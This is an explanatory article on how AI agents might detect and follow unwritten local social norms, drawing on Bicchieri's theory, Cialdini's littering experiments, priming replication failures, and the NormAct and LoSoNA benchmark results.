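# How agents can infer unwritten local norms that no instruction mentions

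## What an unwritten situational norm is

A social norm is an informal rule of conduct that the members of a group expect one another to follow. Most people who follow such rules would struggle to write them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares them to a grammar because both separate the acceptable from the unacceptable, though nobody designed them. Some norms apply almost everywhere, while others are situational and apply in a particular kind of place or occasion, such as silence in a library. A norm is tacit when nobody states it to the newcomer, the person or machine that enters a group without knowing its rules.

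Artificial agents are newcomers nearly everywhere. Suppose a robot is told to fetch a flat white, and five people are standing in a loose line facing the counter, with no rope or sign. The robot has to know that the line is a queue and that new arrivals join at the back. It also has to know that the man studying the menu a metre away may or may not be in the line, and that a customer who comes back for a missing lid can go straight to the front.

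A traveller is on an evening train where nobody speaks above a murmur, and tells a voice assistant to ring a hotel and confirm a booking. The request doesn't cover how loudly to talk or whether the call should wait until the next station. Similarly, a robot taking a parcel to room 12 meets someone coming the other way in an office corridor barely wide enough for two. It has to pick a side early enough for the other person to see which one it has chosen.

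### A rule held up by expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by the beliefs of the people who follow them. In Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* (2017), a social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe two things:

- that most people in their reference network follow it (the empirical expectation);
- that most people in that network think one ought to follow it (the normative expectation).

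The reference network is the people who matter to a given choice. They can be relatives in a distant village or, in a café, a few strangers. "Prefer" means only that the person would choose to conform, all things considered, so someone who hates queueing can still prefer to queue.

*The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006) gives an earlier and more formal version. A rule R is a social norm in a population P, for a type of situation S, if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies in S, and prefers to follow R in S given the two expectations. Some of these people need only believe that others expect them to conform. The rest must also believe that violators may face a sanction, which is any response that leaves the violator worse off, from a frown to exclusion. The population follows the norm only if enough of these people believe the conditions hold, so a norm can exist in a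 population that is not currently following it.

The queue shows why the conditions matter. Suppose two customers reach the counter together, and each can wait or push in. A customer who cares only about time ranks the outcomes like this, from best to worst: push alone, both wait, both push, wait alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by pushing, whatever the other does, so both push and end up worse off than if both had waited. On Bicchieri's account, a norm changes the ranking for those who follow it: both wait, both push, push alone, wait alone. Waiting is now the best reply to waiting, and pushing is still the best reply to pushing. Which happens depends on what each customer expects the other to do, so a queue can break down quickly once a few people stop expecting others to wait.

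The rule is also more specific than "stand in line". Bicchieri asks students to imagine a stranger who pays the first person in a cinema queue to let him in ahead of her. The students are outraged, since everyone behind him now waits one person longer. If the stranger was already last in line and pays to swap places with her, nobody else loses anything. Many people still dislike the deal, but they usually feel they have no right to complain. Self-interest does not explain all of the anger. Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, reports that concertgoers were equally upset whether someone pushed in ahead of them or behind them. An intruder behind them does not lengthen their wait, so they seem to mind that he did something people ought not to do.

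### Habits, conventions, laws and moral rules

A useful test for telling a social norm from its neighbours is to ask what people would do if everyone around them stopped.

People keep up a habit even when others don't. Bicchieri gives the example of people in Pittsburgh, who wear coats in winter and would do so whatever their neighbours wore. The quiet carriage may be silent at six in the morning because everyone is asleep, and at six in the evening because everyone disapproves of noise. A newcomer cannot tell which is the reason just by listening.

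People who follow a convention would gladly switch to an alternative if everyone else did. *The Rules We Live By* quotes the standard definition, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969. A convention is a regularity in a recurring situation that almost everyone follows and expects others to follow. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and when almost everyone conforms, they want anyone else to conform too. Some other regularity would have worked in the same way if it had been the general practice. All this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In game theory, a convention is one of at least two strict equilibria of a coordination game. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who deviates alone does worse.

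Keeping right in the corridor fits this well. Keeping left would work equally well, and nobody gains by walking into people. Bicchieri drops part of Lewis's account and argues that, once a convention is in place, each person needs only a correct belief about what the others will do. That makes the corridor the easiest of the three scenes for a machine, at least until breaking the convention starts to harm other people. Bicchieri argues that a convention then becomes a social norm, as with traffic conventions, where drivers who ignore them endanger others and get blamed for it.

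An agent can look up a law but not an unwritten norm. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) explains that the state establishes a legal rule explicitly and specifies whom it binds and what happens to those who break it. A social norm has vaguer boundaries and no datable origin, and people enforce it with penalties such as ridicule and gossip.

Moral rules differ from social norms in whether other people's behaviour excuses breaking them. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable defence for breaking a social norm, but "all the other soldiers did it" is no defence for killing prisoners, because allegiance to a moral rule does not, at least in principle, depend on what others do. Whether a rule is social or moral can also depend on the person, since fairness can be a social norm for one person and a moral commitment for another. Still, the distinction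 matters for an agent that learns from its surroundings. It should stop queueing if the queue dissolves, but it should not abandon the rule against hurting people because those around it start hurting each other.

### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists distinguish the descriptive norm, what most people in a situation do, from the injunctive norm, what most people there approve or disapprove of. (Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for behaviour that people prefer only because they expect others to behave that way.) The two usually agree, which makes them easy to confuse. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) built a situation in which the two norms conflict.

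The subjects were 127 hospital visitors walking back to their cars in a parking garage. The experimenters had covered the floor with litter, so the descriptive norm favoured littering for every visitor. They left the litter scattered for some visitors and swept it into three large piles for others, as a sign that somebody disapproved of it. (The idea came from an earlier study, in which visitors almost stopped littering after the wind blew the litter into a neat line against a wall.) On the way, each visitor passed a stranger who either dropped a handbill in plain view or just walked by. Each driver then found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin in sight, and a hidden observer noted whether it ended up on the floor.

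| | Stranger walked by | Stranger dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered litter | 33% littered | 45% littered |
| Swept litter | 29% littered | 18% littered |

When the stranger only walked by, sweeping made almost no difference. When the stranger littered, which drew attention to the floor, the gap was large, at 45% against 18% (about 14 of 31 drivers against 5 of 28). The stranger's littering pushed behaviour in opposite directions, depending on which norm the surroundings brought to mind.

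The groups are small, and although the interaction is statistically significant (p < .03), neither the rise from 33% to 45% nor the fall from 29% to 18% is significant alone. Cialdini and colleagues also noted a rival explanation, that a person who drops paper beside neatly swept piles may look especially obnoxious and onlookers may not want to resemble him. Even so, the design isolates a mistake that a machine could easily make. An agent that estimated the rule by counting litter would have reached the same answer in both garages and missed the evidence of disapproval, which lay in how somebody had arranged the litter.

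### Why these norms are hard to write down

Situational norms are hard to learn partly because they are tacit. Prohibitions are the hardest to detect, because there is nothing to see when people obey them. *The Rules We Live By* mentions the rules against staring at passers-by and touching people one does not know well, which foreigners can learn only by trial and error. Positive duties can also be hard to see. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull found that the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to repay. An observer would have seen little reciprocity among the Ik, even though a norm of reciprocity shaped their whole day.

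Unwritten situational norms are also local. In an encyclopedia entry on how people think about norms, Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) describe an early human tendency to identify, adopt and enforce the rules of one's own community, and these rules differ between communities. Bicchieri contrasts an office's dress-down Friday, which anyone may ignore, with the dress code of a Los Angeles gang, which punishes members who break it. A norm can also apply in one train carriage but not the next.

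These norms are also defeasible, meaning they hold by default but give way when certain other facts are present. Bicchieri thinks almost every norm has accepted exceptions. People should return favours, but hardship excuses them, and a favour that looks like a bribe may not need to be returned. The customer with the missing lid is one such exception, and someone who feels faint and needs water is presumably another.

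Unwritten norms also change without notice. Bicchieri's friends wore jeans to work when everyone else wore suits, then wore suits the following Friday and found that more colleagues had switched to jeans. A government can sometimes change a convention in a day, as Sweden did on 3 September 1967 when it moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right, but no authority can do the same for how loudly people talk on trains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ryan Muldoon's argument that there is no simple way to change a social norm deliberately, as there is with a law.

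A designer can write some of these norms into an agent's instructions, but not all of them. A "quiet carriage" sign puts one norm in writing, and it helps. But it does not settle whether a parent may whisper to a child or whether a ten-second call is tolerable, and whoever wrote it probably never considered either case. A complete list would need entries for rules that its author follows without noticing, for groups the author has never met, and for exceptions that nobody has yet had to make.

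If Bicchieri is right, even a correct entry has a deeper defect, because it leaves out the conditions under which people care about the norm. For example, an agent that follows the written sentence "join the back of the queue" will stand where the queue used to be when a delayed train arrives and the line on the platform turns into a crowd.

### Norms as whatever a group sanctions

A rival tradition leaves expectations out of the definition. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and get punished when they do not. Recent work on artificial agents takes a similar approach. It draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, who modeled how legal order could survive without police or courts. In their model, two buyers deal with one seller, and only a boycott by both deters the seller from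 cheating either. The buyers therefore need a shared scheme for classifying acts as wrongful or not.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) adapts the model to groups that enforce their rules only through voluntary punishment by members. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) defines human normativity as the systems by which a group marks behaviours as punishable and coordinates punishment by third parties. Under this definition, a rule with no evident purpose (a "silly rule" in this literature) is as much a norm as a ban on theft, provided people enforce it.

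An agent can observe sanctions directly, but it cannot observe people's expectations. If it has what researchers call normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them and adjust, it could learn to follow many norms without any theory of what bystanders believe. It would still have to recognise sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that what counts as a sanction is also a matter of convention, and that people may show disapproval by laughing nervously, complaining or gossiping to third parties. These conventions generally apply more widely than the rules they enforce, so an agent that has learned to recognise disapproval in a café can probably recognise it on a train.

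The sanction view has more trouble explaining norms that people follow when nobody is watching. Bicchieri gives the example of a traveller who tips at a motorway diner he will never visit again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view is also too broad. Someone who obeys a ban on nude sunbathing purely to avoid the penalty has a decisive reason to comply whatever anyone else does, unlike someone in a queue, whose reason to wait depends on others waiting too.

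Under Bicchieri's definition, the agent instead needs to learn what people believe about one another. These beliefs are harder to observe, though researchers can study them by asking people to guess what others think. Bicchieri suggests that many women who wear a veil may privately dislike it, while each believes that the others think she ought to wear one. A survey of private opinions would find little support for the rule, and a newcomer who relied on that survey would misjudge how people react when someone breaks it. The philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues argue that a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the group hold the supporting attitude themselves and know that others hold it. Theirs may be the better theory of what norms are, but Bicchieri's looks more useful for a newcomer who has to predict how people will react.

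The two definitions overlap in practice, since Bicchieri's formal version already allows for people who conform because others may punish them. They differ on cases where nobody reacts to a violation. In the 1980s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had assistants push into 129 queues in New York. They stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, and left after a minute or as soon as someone told them off. According to *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (2008), someone in the line reacted only about half the time, even counting dirty looks, and people physically ejected the intruder 10% of the time. (Bicchieri puts the share of negative reactions at more than half.) If each intrusion independently has a 50% chance of drawing a reaction, a newcomer who watches three queue-jumpers will see all three go unchallenged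 about one time in eight, even though the norm against pushing in is fully in force. An agent should therefore treat a sanction as strong evidence that a norm exists, but the absence of a sanction as only weak evidence that it doesn't.

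## Noticing that a norm applies

An agent can weigh the evidence about a norm only once it suspects that there is one. In the café, the robot's camera picks up five people, a counter, a chalkboard, a pram and a bag on a chair. Most of this is irrelevant to how the robot may get the coffee. The relevant parts are the line the people form and the direction they face. These are norm cues, meaning perceptible things that indicate which norm applies, but nothing in the image distinguishes them from irrelevant details like the pram.

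Some cues are harder to spot than a line of people. On the train, the cue is that a full carriage is almost silent. In the corridor, it is the width of the passage compared with the combined width of the robot and the oncoming person. A violation can also be a cue. *The Silence of the Library* (Aarts and Dijksterhuis, 2003) recounts another of Cialdini's littering experiments, in which students who found handbills in their mailboxes dropped fewer on a clean floor than on a littered one, and fewest when the only litter was a nearly finished piece of watermelon. The watermelon apparently drew attention to the norm against littering, as the littering stranger did in the swept garage.

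The instruction gives only the goal, so the robot has to perceive the line, realise that the line matters for its errand, and change its plan. It can fail at any of these steps.

### The library experiments

Aarts and Dijksterhuis proposed that people store situational norms as mental links between a place and a behaviour. On this view, someone on the way to a library starts to behave quietly without deciding to. They expected the link to work only when the person intends to visit the place, since somebody walking past the library to the cafeteria has no reason to be quiet.

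They first checked that students treat silence in a library as a norm. Sixty-six students rated, among other things, how quiet they are in libraries, how quiet they think most people are there, and how strongly people important to them think they ought to be quiet. In an analysis of all the answers together, only students' beliefs about what those important people think they ought to do predicted how quiet they said they were. Such a belief is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation.

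In the first experiment, 50 students looked at a photograph for 30 seconds. Some saw the inside of a library and expected to visit it afterwards, some saw the same picture but only had to study it, and the rest saw a railway platform that they expected to visit. Nobody appeared in either picture. The students then pressed a key to indicate whether strings of letters were real words. Those who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 for those who only studied the library picture and 578 for the platform group. The three groups did not differ reliably on neutral words.

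The second experiment measured behaviour. Another 69 students went through the same three conditions and then read ten words aloud into a headset microphone, supposedly to help design communication systems. The students who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.2 decibels, while the other two groups spoke at 84.6 and 84.5. Mood, arousal and how often they used the library did not explain the difference, though all the students had been there in the past month.

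The third experiment tested whether the effect depends on how strongly people link the place with the norm. A month beforehand, the researchers measured how quickly students agreed that words like "well-mannered" describe how one should behave in an expensive restaurant. In the experiment, the students saw either that restaurant or the platform, expected to visit it, and ate a crumbly biscuit in front of a hidden camera. The restaurant group cleared away crumbs 1.8 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the platform group. Within the restaurant group, students who had agreed more quickly cleared crumbs more often (r = −.65 between reaction time and clearing). The platform group showed no such relation.

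### How well the priming results hold up

Signs of human presence, such as a glass of wine on a table, may help people notice that a norm applies, but the retracted paper *Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008) is no evidence that they do. It reported that norms seem more important to people, and that people intend to follow them more, when a place shows such signs. If true, this would be useful to robot designers, since a camera can detect a wine glass. The journal retracted the paper after its second author, the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel, was found to have fabricated data on a large scale. Retraction Watch's *The 39 retractions* records that the same journal withdrew five of Stapel's articles together, and the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) gives the investigators' total as 55 fraudulent publications.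 The investigators found no sign that his co-authors knew.

The library experiments are not under the same suspicion, but they are priming studies, and priming findings have often failed to replicate. Priming means exposing people to an idea in the hope of influencing what they think or do next. In the best-known example, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that independent preregistered studies largely failed to reproduce such effects. Bhaskaran's *Can thinking of a professor really make you smarter* describes a failed attempt to repeat another of Dijksterhuis's results, that thinking about professors improves test scores.

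The largest test concerns judgements of other people. In a classic study, participants who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated an ambiguous character about 3 points more hostile, on a scale from 0 to 10, than participants who had unscrambled mostly neutral ones. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (2018) covers 26 repetitions with 7,373 people and reports an average difference of 0.08 points. It concludes that current methods do not produce a routinely detectable effect.

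The library results also look fragile in themselves. The groups had about 17 to 23 members each, and the main tests of the three experiments gave p-values just under .04, .04 and .03. A solid effect would usually produce some much smaller values. The students' voices dropped by about 1.4 decibels, less than half the 3.2-decibel gap between the men and the women in the same experiment. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003) reports two further experiments on whether the effect depends on how inclined people are to conform, but these are not an independent check because the original researchers ran them.

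The claim that a picture lowers people's voices is therefore doubtful. Treating a cue as relevant only in relation to what the agent is about to do is still sensible engineering, and doesn't depend on that claim. A delivery robot passing a library, for example, can ignore the library. However, "about to do" has to include passing through a place, because a robot that crosses the quiet carriage to reach the next one can disturb everyone in it, even though it has no task there.

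### Reaching the goal and missing the norm

Researchers can test whether a machine notices norms without settling how people do it. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, built 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can achieve an ordinary goal either with or without breaking an unstated norm. They cover eleven tasks, with 50 scenes each:

- crossing a road and collecting a parcel from a busy pickup point;
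- asking for directions near people who are talking, giving way to someone, and walking up to a person before answering them;
- turning off a tap, putting back a mop and washing a used bowl;
- staying out of a friend's bedroom, leaving a host's belongings alone, and letting an elderly companion sit down first.

The agent in each scene is a language model that can also process images. It receives a first-person view, a copy of that view with the objects numbered, the goal, and a fixed list of 18 actions, such as taking an object, speaking to someone, knocking on a door or waiting. It then plans a sequence of actions. It can plan up to three times, with a new view after each round, and stops when it judges the task complete. The researchers confirmed that every scene has at least one solution that respects the norm.

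The agent receives one score for achieving the goal and another for following the norm. The norm score covers the whole sequence, so an agent that walks across the road outside the crossing fails even if it arrives safely. Joint success requires both, which matters because in some tasks an agent can satisfy the norm by doing nothing.

Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene with three levels of hint, and changed nothing else between versions. In the road scene, the model with no hint had only the instruction to go to the bin on the other side. The category hint added "Please follow traffic rules", and the most specific version stated the rule itself, to use the crosswalk.

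Without a hint, the models achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. The most common outcome, in 779 of the 1,650 trials, was that they achieved the goal but broke the norm. The table below gives the averages for the three models, with each failed trial counted under one cause.

| | No hint | Category hint | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the norm | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
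| Joint success | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Failed: did not recognise the norm | 47.3% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| Failed: gave up the goal or the norm for the other | 6.8% | 18.0% | 21.9% |
| Failed: misread the scene, or turned the hint into the wrong action | 25.6% | 14.7% | 15.0% |

Failures to recognise the norm fall by about three quarters between the first column and the last, while failures to reconcile the norm with the goal roughly triple. A language model assigned the causes of failure, so the exact percentages are rough, but the shift is large. Noticing the norm is the biggest obstacle at the start, but not the only one, since the models still fail half the time when the instruction states the rule.

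Compliance also varied widely between tasks. For giving way to a person, it rose from 38% with no hint to 97% with the rule stated. For staying out of the bedroom, it rose from 0.7% to 71%. Compliance in the queue task rose much less, from 9% with no hint to 35% with a category hint and 32% when the instruction told the model not to cut in line. To comply, the agent had to go to the end of the line or wait there before collecting its parcel. Some models may have known the rule but been unable to work out where the line ended, though the published scores aren't enough to tell.

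Compliance without a hint was zero for putting back the mop and for washing the bowl. These results are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because in both tasks the duty arises after the agent has achieved the goal, and the agent decides when it has finished. A person who eats some bread and leaves the bowl until later has not obviously broken a norm. But excluding both tasks raises average compliance without a hint only from 24.7% to about 30%, so they do not explain the low average.

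### Facts about the scene or general rules

When an agent fails to follow norms, a designer could give it more norms or describe the parts of the scene that matter. NormAct compares these two remedies on all 550 scenes, using only Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers wrote scene descriptions that gave relevant facts without stating the rule. For the queue, they wrote that several people were "already standing in an ordered line" near the pickup point. The general norms came from NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 situational norms. A search system retrieved the five that best matched the task, the visible objects and the location.

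| Text added to the goal | Achieved the goal | Followed the norm | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Category hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Relevant facts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the facts worked nearly as well as stating the rule, and retrieving norms hardly worked, so Gemini 3 Pro evidently had most of the norms already. Once it had read that there was an ordered line, it could usually work out what to do. Zhao and colleagues conclude that identifying the relevant visual evidence is harder for the model than accessing general knowledge of norms. Hints from NormPredictor, a small model that the researchers trained to provide them, raised compliance to 50.2%.

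That conclusion seems right for this model and these scenes, but the comparison favors scene descriptions more than it first appears to. The person who wrote the descriptions had already picked out the line and left out the toys, walls and bystanders. The 67.1% therefore measures how well the model reasons after someone else has noticed what matters, and an agent in a real café would have to produce the description itself.

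Some of the descriptions also hint at the norm. The bedroom description mentions the open door and adds that the agent needs to consider whether to go in, which nearly states the norm. That wording appears in only 50 of the 550 scenes, so it can account for at most 9 points of the 45-point rise. But the description about asking for directions also mentions that one person nearby seems to be free, which nearly gives away the answer.

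The poor result for retrieval is harder to interpret because nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene. If the search returned advice about tipping couriers when the model needed a rule about queues, the result reflects a bad search and is little evidence about the value of knowing norms. A perfect search would have returned something like the stated rule, which raised compliance to 70.4%. The result does show that a designer can't simply attach a large collection of norms to an agent and expect ordinary text matching to find the right one. Finding it takes the same judgement about what matters in the scene that the agent lacked.

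The descriptions also reduced goal achievement by 10 points. In about 17% of scenes, the model followed the norm but failed to do what the instruction asked, compared with about 2% without any hint.

These results come from short episodes in tidy computer-generated scenes, and each model attempted each scene once per condition. Some of the norms, like using a crossing, are close to formal rules, and others would not hold everywhere. All three models now have stronger successors, so the absolute scores may be out of date.

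### Hidden norms in group chats

NormAct mostly tests norms that a well-travelled person would already know. Some norms are so local that the only cue is how the people present have been behaving. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests language models on these norms using 38 synthetic group chats. In each chat, the members follow an unstated norm, and the last message invites a reply that will either fit it or not. One group answers yes/no questions with just "yes" or "no", another never apologises when somebody points out an obvious mistake, and a third responds to bad news with practical questions and no sympathy.

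Each chat has 20 to 34 messages, of which only two or three demonstrate the norm and the rest are ordinary conversation. The researchers made a version of each candidate chat without the demonstrations and gave it to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They discarded the chat if the model's reply already followed the norm. Every remaining norm therefore conflicts with how at least one polite assistant behaves by default. This filtering makes the test a clean measure of adaptation, but it also means the scores do not estimate how often a model would offend people in a typical group chat, where ordinary politeness is often what the group expects.

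Each model wrote three replies per chat under each of four prompts, and passed if at least two of the three followed the norm. The average score was 33.2% with a plain request for the next message. Asking the models to answer only the latest message made no real difference (32.6%), and neither did advising them to pay attention to the group's tone, relationships and "local habits" (32.2%). Telling them that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm raised the average to 46.1%.

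That average describes almost none of the eight models well.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told a norm may be present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

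Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for about four fifths of the total improvement. The other six models rose from 30% to 34% on average, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. With only 38 chats, each chat is worth 2.6 points, so most of the smaller differences could easily be noise. Noise can't easily explain the two large gains, and the 95% interval for Gemini's 47-point rise runs from 32 to 63 points. Gemini's exact score calls for some caution because a Gemini model also screened the chats and judged the replies, but Claude Fable 5 improved nearly as much.

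For these two models, at least, the difficulty lies in suspecting that a norm exists. They could work out the norm from two or three examples, but usually didn't look for it unprompted. When Winiarek and colleagues used a prompt that told models to find similar earlier messages and copy the pattern of response, scores came close to the maximum.

A designer could therefore add a standing reminder to look for local norms, which takes almost no effort. LoSoNA suggests that this would help some models a great deal and others not at all. NormAct's category hints offer only limited support for the idea, because they give the agent more information than a standing reminder would. Someone had already worked out that the scene called for traffic rules rather than, for instance, respect for privacy. An agent with one all-purpose reminder would have to work that out itself.

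A reminder might also make an agent see norms that aren't there, and neither benchmark can properly detect this. Every scene in NormAct and every chat in LoSoNA contains a norm, so an agent that always assumes there is one is always right. NormAct's goal score would penalise an agent too cautious to finish its task, but LoSoNA has no equivalent. A test for this mistake would need scenes where the agent should go ahead. For example, the traveller's assistant should place a call in an ordinary carriage even if the three people nearby happen to be reading.

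## What norm collections and language models already know

An agent that suspects a norm exists still has to guess what it requires. The traveller's assistant can start with a rough idea of how passengers feel about phone calls, then revise it based on what it hears in the carriage. That rough idea is a prior, the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis before it has evidence from the scene. Designers can get priors from collections of norms that paid workers wrote down, or from language models, which learn a lot about norms from their training text.

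### Two collections of written norms

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected rules of thumb for 104,000 one-sentence descriptions of everyday situations. About 62,000 of the descriptions were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one where people confess things and one where they ask whether they behaved badly. The others came from short everyday stories and the Dear Abby advice column. Crowd workers wrote one to five rules that each description brought to mind, as if explaining the basics to a five-year-old.

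The result was 292,000 rules, each joining a judgement to an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Workers also labelled the rules on 12 dimensions, including whether the action is legal, how much pressure people feel to do or avoid it, and how many people would probably agree with the rule. The last label resembles a normative expectation, but it is a stranger's guess about the public rather than a belief about the people in a particular café.

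A rule of thumb gives little indication of where it applies. The blender rule, for example, holds in a block of flats but not in a café that opens at five. The choice of sources probably also skews the collection towards conflict, because people seldom report following a norm, such as joining the back of a queue.

In *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) recorded the circumstances in which each norm applies. For 129 settings, such as a bus or a restaurant, they used GPT-3, an early large language model, to suggest who is usually there and what those people might do. Workers in the United States then described when each behaviour would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected", using constraints on the person's role, attributes such as age, other behaviour, and surroundings such as the time of day. NormBank contains about 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.6 constraints each.

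One entry about noise covers listening to music in an arcade. It is okay if the person is wearing headphones and is neither a cook nor a maintenance worker. Without the headphones, the entry no longer gives permission. The traveller's phone call could have entries like these (an invented example in NormBank's format):

| Behaviour and setting | Constraints | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Talk on the phone, on a train | Role is passenger | Okay |
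| Talk on the phone, on a train | Role is passenger; carriage is almost silent | Unexpected |
| Talk on the phone, on a train | Role is passenger; carriage is almost silent; passenger is reporting a medical emergency | Okay |

Each added fact reverses the label, as expected of a defeasible norm. Constraints can also interact. Ziems and colleagues point out that normally a waiter may drink soda and people may drink soda while working, but a waiter who is working may not. An agent therefore can't find the right label by looking up each fact separately.

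The labels have a serious flaw for an agent that wants to avoid giving offence, because "unexpected" covers both behaviour that people forbid and behaviour that rarely happens. For example, growing tomatoes in a garden in freezing weather without a greenhouse is labelled unexpected. People rarely do this because the tomatoes would die, not because anyone disapproves. The label merges the descriptive norm with the injunctive norm, which Cialdini's parking-garage experiment was designed to separate.

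Individual entries are also unreliable. When other people checked a sample, they judged only 55% of the situations to be correctly labelled. Some disagreement came from differences in background. One annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal at Cambodian New Year, and another, probably unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. This unreliability may partly explain why retrieving entries barely helped the planner in NormAct.

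The same checkers also rated entries that a 2022 version of GPT-3 had written after seeing seven examples. They judged 61% of them correct, about the same share as for the entries people were paid to write. But Ziems and colleagues found GPT-3's entries more conventional than those of a smaller model trained on NormBank.

### Predicting what people approve of

Later models can predict average approval better than almost any individual. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), using 555 scenarios that paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. In an earlier survey, 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate the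 average American rating of each scenario, then compared how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings typically were from the average.

| Model | Average error, in points | Share of people it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The models could answer in decimals, while people had to choose whole numbers. Rounding the models' answers makes little difference, and even Claude Sonnet 4 still beats 96% of the people.

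A bigger problem is that the models predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own ratings. Someone who likes singing on buses but knows that other passengers don't would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. That is partly true, but it's better to give both sides the same task, as the same research group later did. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) compared six models with 320 people who also estimated the average. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the advantage is real, though this is a weaker result than beating nearly everyone.

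The follow-up also found that averaging many people's guesses makes them much more accurate, because people make different errors. Averaging several models' guesses helps little because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Combining guesses from people and models worked best.

Some of the shared mistakes matter for an agent on a quiet train. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.0 on average, but all four models in the 2025 study rated it between 1.0 and 1.9. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings reflected the word's bad connotations and did not account for mumbling being the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The traveller's assistant would need to know this if the call could not wait. Three of the four models also underrated reading in church, perhaps because they treated it as reading a novel instead of a hymn book. Because models share mistakes like these,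 their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks when a designer uses one to check another.

### Why good predictions can go with poor conduct

Without a hint, the models in NormAct followed the norm in only about a quarter of trials, even though the models in the 2025 rating study predicted approval well. The NormAct models were newer, so age doesn't explain the gap.

The main reason is that a rating question specifies the behaviour and the situation, and makes clear that appropriateness is at issue. The traveller's assistant has to work all of this out itself, then think of alternatives such as messaging the hotel, and treat the answer as important enough to delay the task.

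Rating studies also test coarser knowledge than an agent often needs. A model can score well across 555 scenarios by separating obviously bad behavior, such as fighting in church, from obviously fine behavior, such as drinking water in a park. An agent often has to choose between much closer options, such as making a whispered call now or a normal call in ten minutes. An average error of 0.7 points could reverse the ranking of options that close, though it hardly affects comparisons between obviously bad and obviously fine behavior.

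Other tests fall between rating a norm and acting on it. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models 30 short stories, each as text and as a four-panel comic strip. The stories covered five norms, including keeping one's place in a line. The models answered eight questions about each version, such as what the norm was, whether anyone broke it and whether anyone scolded the offender. They averaged 95% accuracy on the text and 84% on the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 99% and 93%.

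These high scores show that the models recognised familiar norms when asked about them. The questions make it clear that a norm is present, and six of the eight need only a yes or no. The drop from text to pictures still matters for a robot, which has to work from images. The models also scored lower, with a median of 75%, on stories in which a bystander tells off other bystanders for letting a violation pass. EgoNormia, which Rezaei and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether models understand physical and social norms in first-person video, which is closer to a robot's point of view.

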